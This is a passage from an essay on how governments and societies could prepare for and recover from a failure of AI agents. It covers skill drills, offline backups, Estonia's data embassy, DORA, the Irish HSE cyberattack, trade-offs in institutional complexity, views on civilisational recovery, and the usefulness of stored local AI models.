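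Regular practice keeps people able to apply the rules, but they need a lot of it. In the model by Park and colleagues, people who did a fifth of the work without AI still had less than a third of full skill. Giving a small group plenty of practice makes more sense than giving everyone a little. That group could run the emergency service and teach others if the failure lasted.

Switching off the agents for a drill would reveal problems such as out-of-date emergency forms, or a password known only to someone who has retired. Four days of drills a year would be far too little to keep anyone skilled, because they would take up less than 2% of working days. *When all computers shut down*, an account of a cyberattack on a general hospital, recommends simulating a shutdown. It also found that restoring patient records and medical images helped most in returning the hospital to normal, which suggests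 practising their recovery first.

Keeping readable records probably gives the most protection for the money. A list of a million pensioners, with their bank details and monthly payments, might take up 200 megabytes and fit on a memory stick. An agency could save an encrypted copy every night and keep it away from its main network. Case files need more thought, because a person taking over has to see what the agent decided, which rule it applied and what it was waiting for. Straw and colleagues describe doctors who lost the system that held chemotherapy doses and had to reconstruct the doses from memory.

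Estonia keeps copies of its most important registers in a data centre in Luxembourg, under an agreement that gives them protection similar to an embassy's. If someone destroyed the servers in Estonia, the government could still establish who its citizens were and who owned which land. This arrangement requires a second site, a secure connection and another set of machines to defend. It also protects only the data, so a copy of the tax register would be little help if nobody could work out a tax bill.

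A second AI supplier can cover for the first, though both may fail together. To guard against that, an office could keep an open-weight model on its own computers. This backup would probably be weaker than the office's usual model, and the office would have to pay for machines that mostly sat idle and test the backup whenever the rules changed.

The European Union requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to do some of this preparation. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, most must test their plans for computer failures at least once a year. They also need a plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function. A government could impose similar duties on its own tax and welfare offices.

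But the Irish attack suggests that a duty to find weaknesses isn't enough. Internal auditors had warned the HSE about outdated software in 2018 and about its backups in 2019. Managers accepted the recommendations, and the HSE acknowledged the weaknesses in its annual statements, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General. The attack and the recovery cost the HSE €51 million in 2021, not counting much of the extra staff time, and it later estimated that better security would cost nearly €657 million over seven years. An organisation can know about a problem for years and still put off paying that much to fix it. Switching off the agents for a day and counting how many people still received their money would be a harder test to pass than a review of the continuity plan.

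### Holding back some complexity

The last remedy is to simplify while the AI still works, or to avoid adding so much complexity. In the square-root example, a society gives up surprisingly little by doing this.

| Complexity | Net benefit with AI | Net benefit if AI fails and skills survive | Net benefit if AI fails and skills are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0 | −50 |
| 64 | 48 | 16 | −16 |
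| 49 | 45.5 | 21 | −3.5 |
| 36 | 42 | 24 | 6 |
| 25 | 37.5 | 25 | 12.5 |

If the society stops at 64 instead of 100, it gives up 2 in a normal year but reduces its worst loss from 50 to 16. If it stops at 36, it gives up 8 and never runs at a loss. The first cuts sacrifice little because the last institutions the society added produced barely more than they used. This is true near the top of any smooth curve, although nobody knows where the top is for a real government.

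Average results are a poor guide when one bad year could use up all the reserves. A government that looked only at averages might still choose 100, because if skills disappear, stopping at 64 gives a better average result only when the AI is out of action in more than one year in 18. A government could also make different choices for different programs. For example, it could keep pension and emergency rules simple enough for people to apply by hand, and let agents handle a far more complicated system of research grants, which could stop for a year without anyone going hungry.

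### Would civilisation recover?

Most people in the Roman Empire and the Maya cities lived by farming, so many could feed themselves after their rulers had gone. About a quarter of the world's workers still farm, but in Britain and the United States the share is below 2%, and most farmers there need diesel, fertiliser and bought seed. Kemp has compared civilisation to a ladder that loses its lower rungs as people climb, so a short fall does little harm but people who fall from high up have nothing to grab. He thinks many ancient collapses left ordinary people better off, but that a global one now would be far worse because people depend heavily on specialised work and distant suppliers.

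The philosopher Toby Ord is more hopeful about the very long run. In *The Precipice* (2020), he points out that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people without ending European civilisation. People also developed farming and cities independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that doing so didn't require extraordinary luck. Survivors of a modern collapse would have advantages that the first city builders lacked, such as metal salvaged from ruins.

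William MacAskill, another philosopher, reaches a similar conclusion in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). If a catastrophe killed 99% of the world's people, the roughly 80 million survivors would still have many libraries and the crops that farmers had improved over thousands of years. MacAskill worries more about coal, because people have already burned much of what was easy to reach, and a society might need it to industrialise again.

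These are good reasons to expect some kind of recovery eventually, but they are little help in estimating how long it would take. The first farmers needed thousands of years to develop cities. The Black Death left governments, skills and trade routes in place, so it is weak evidence about a disaster that destroyed them. Haydn Belfield, whose chapter in *How Worlds Collapse* connects research on past collapses with research on threats to humanity's future, treats recovery as a separate question. People might survive without rebuilding, or might rebuild something worse. Kemp would add that a return to large states isn't necessarily an improvement for the people living under them.

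An AI failure would be a much smaller disaster than the ones Ord and MacAskill have in mind, provided it didn't set off a war or an epidemic. The fields, power stations and libraries would survive, as would nearly everyone who had worked in them. The greatest danger would come in the first weeks. Suppose a city's shops and warehouses hold ten days' food, and people need three weeks to organise deliveries without AI. The city then has to get through 11 days on whatever households have stored and other places can send. If people could restart even basic deliveries within a week, the same failure would cause queues instead of hunger. Roman argues more generally that the fragility of modern systems is more worrying than the severity of any particular catastrophe.

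### Could stored AI models help?

Survivors of a wider collapse might have a resource that no earlier society had: an AI model that runs on a laptop. A model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about 4 gigabytes when compressed and can run on a good laptop, which a solar panel could power. It could explain how to purify water, set a broken bone or repair a pump, and it could adapt its advice to the tools someone had. A library might hold the same information, but a person would have to find the right book and understand it.

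The most capable models would be much harder to use. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 500 gigabytes of fast memory, which usually means several specialised processors, along with cooling and a reliable electricity supply. Companies also keep their best models on their own computers, so most survivors would have no copy.

Even a small model would be useful only for a limited time. Laptops wear out, memory chips can lose data after years without power, and nobody could make replacements without the mines, factories and specialised machines that the electronics industry depends on. Survivors would therefore benefit from copying the most useful instructions onto paper in the first few years.

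They would also have to find out which instructions were right. They could try a farming method on a small plot before risking the whole harvest, but a wrong dose of medicine might kill the first patient. If a power failure had caused the collapse, a stored model would be as good as before. But if a flaw common to many models had caused it, the copy on the laptop might have the same flaw, and people might be reluctant to trust it even if it didn't.
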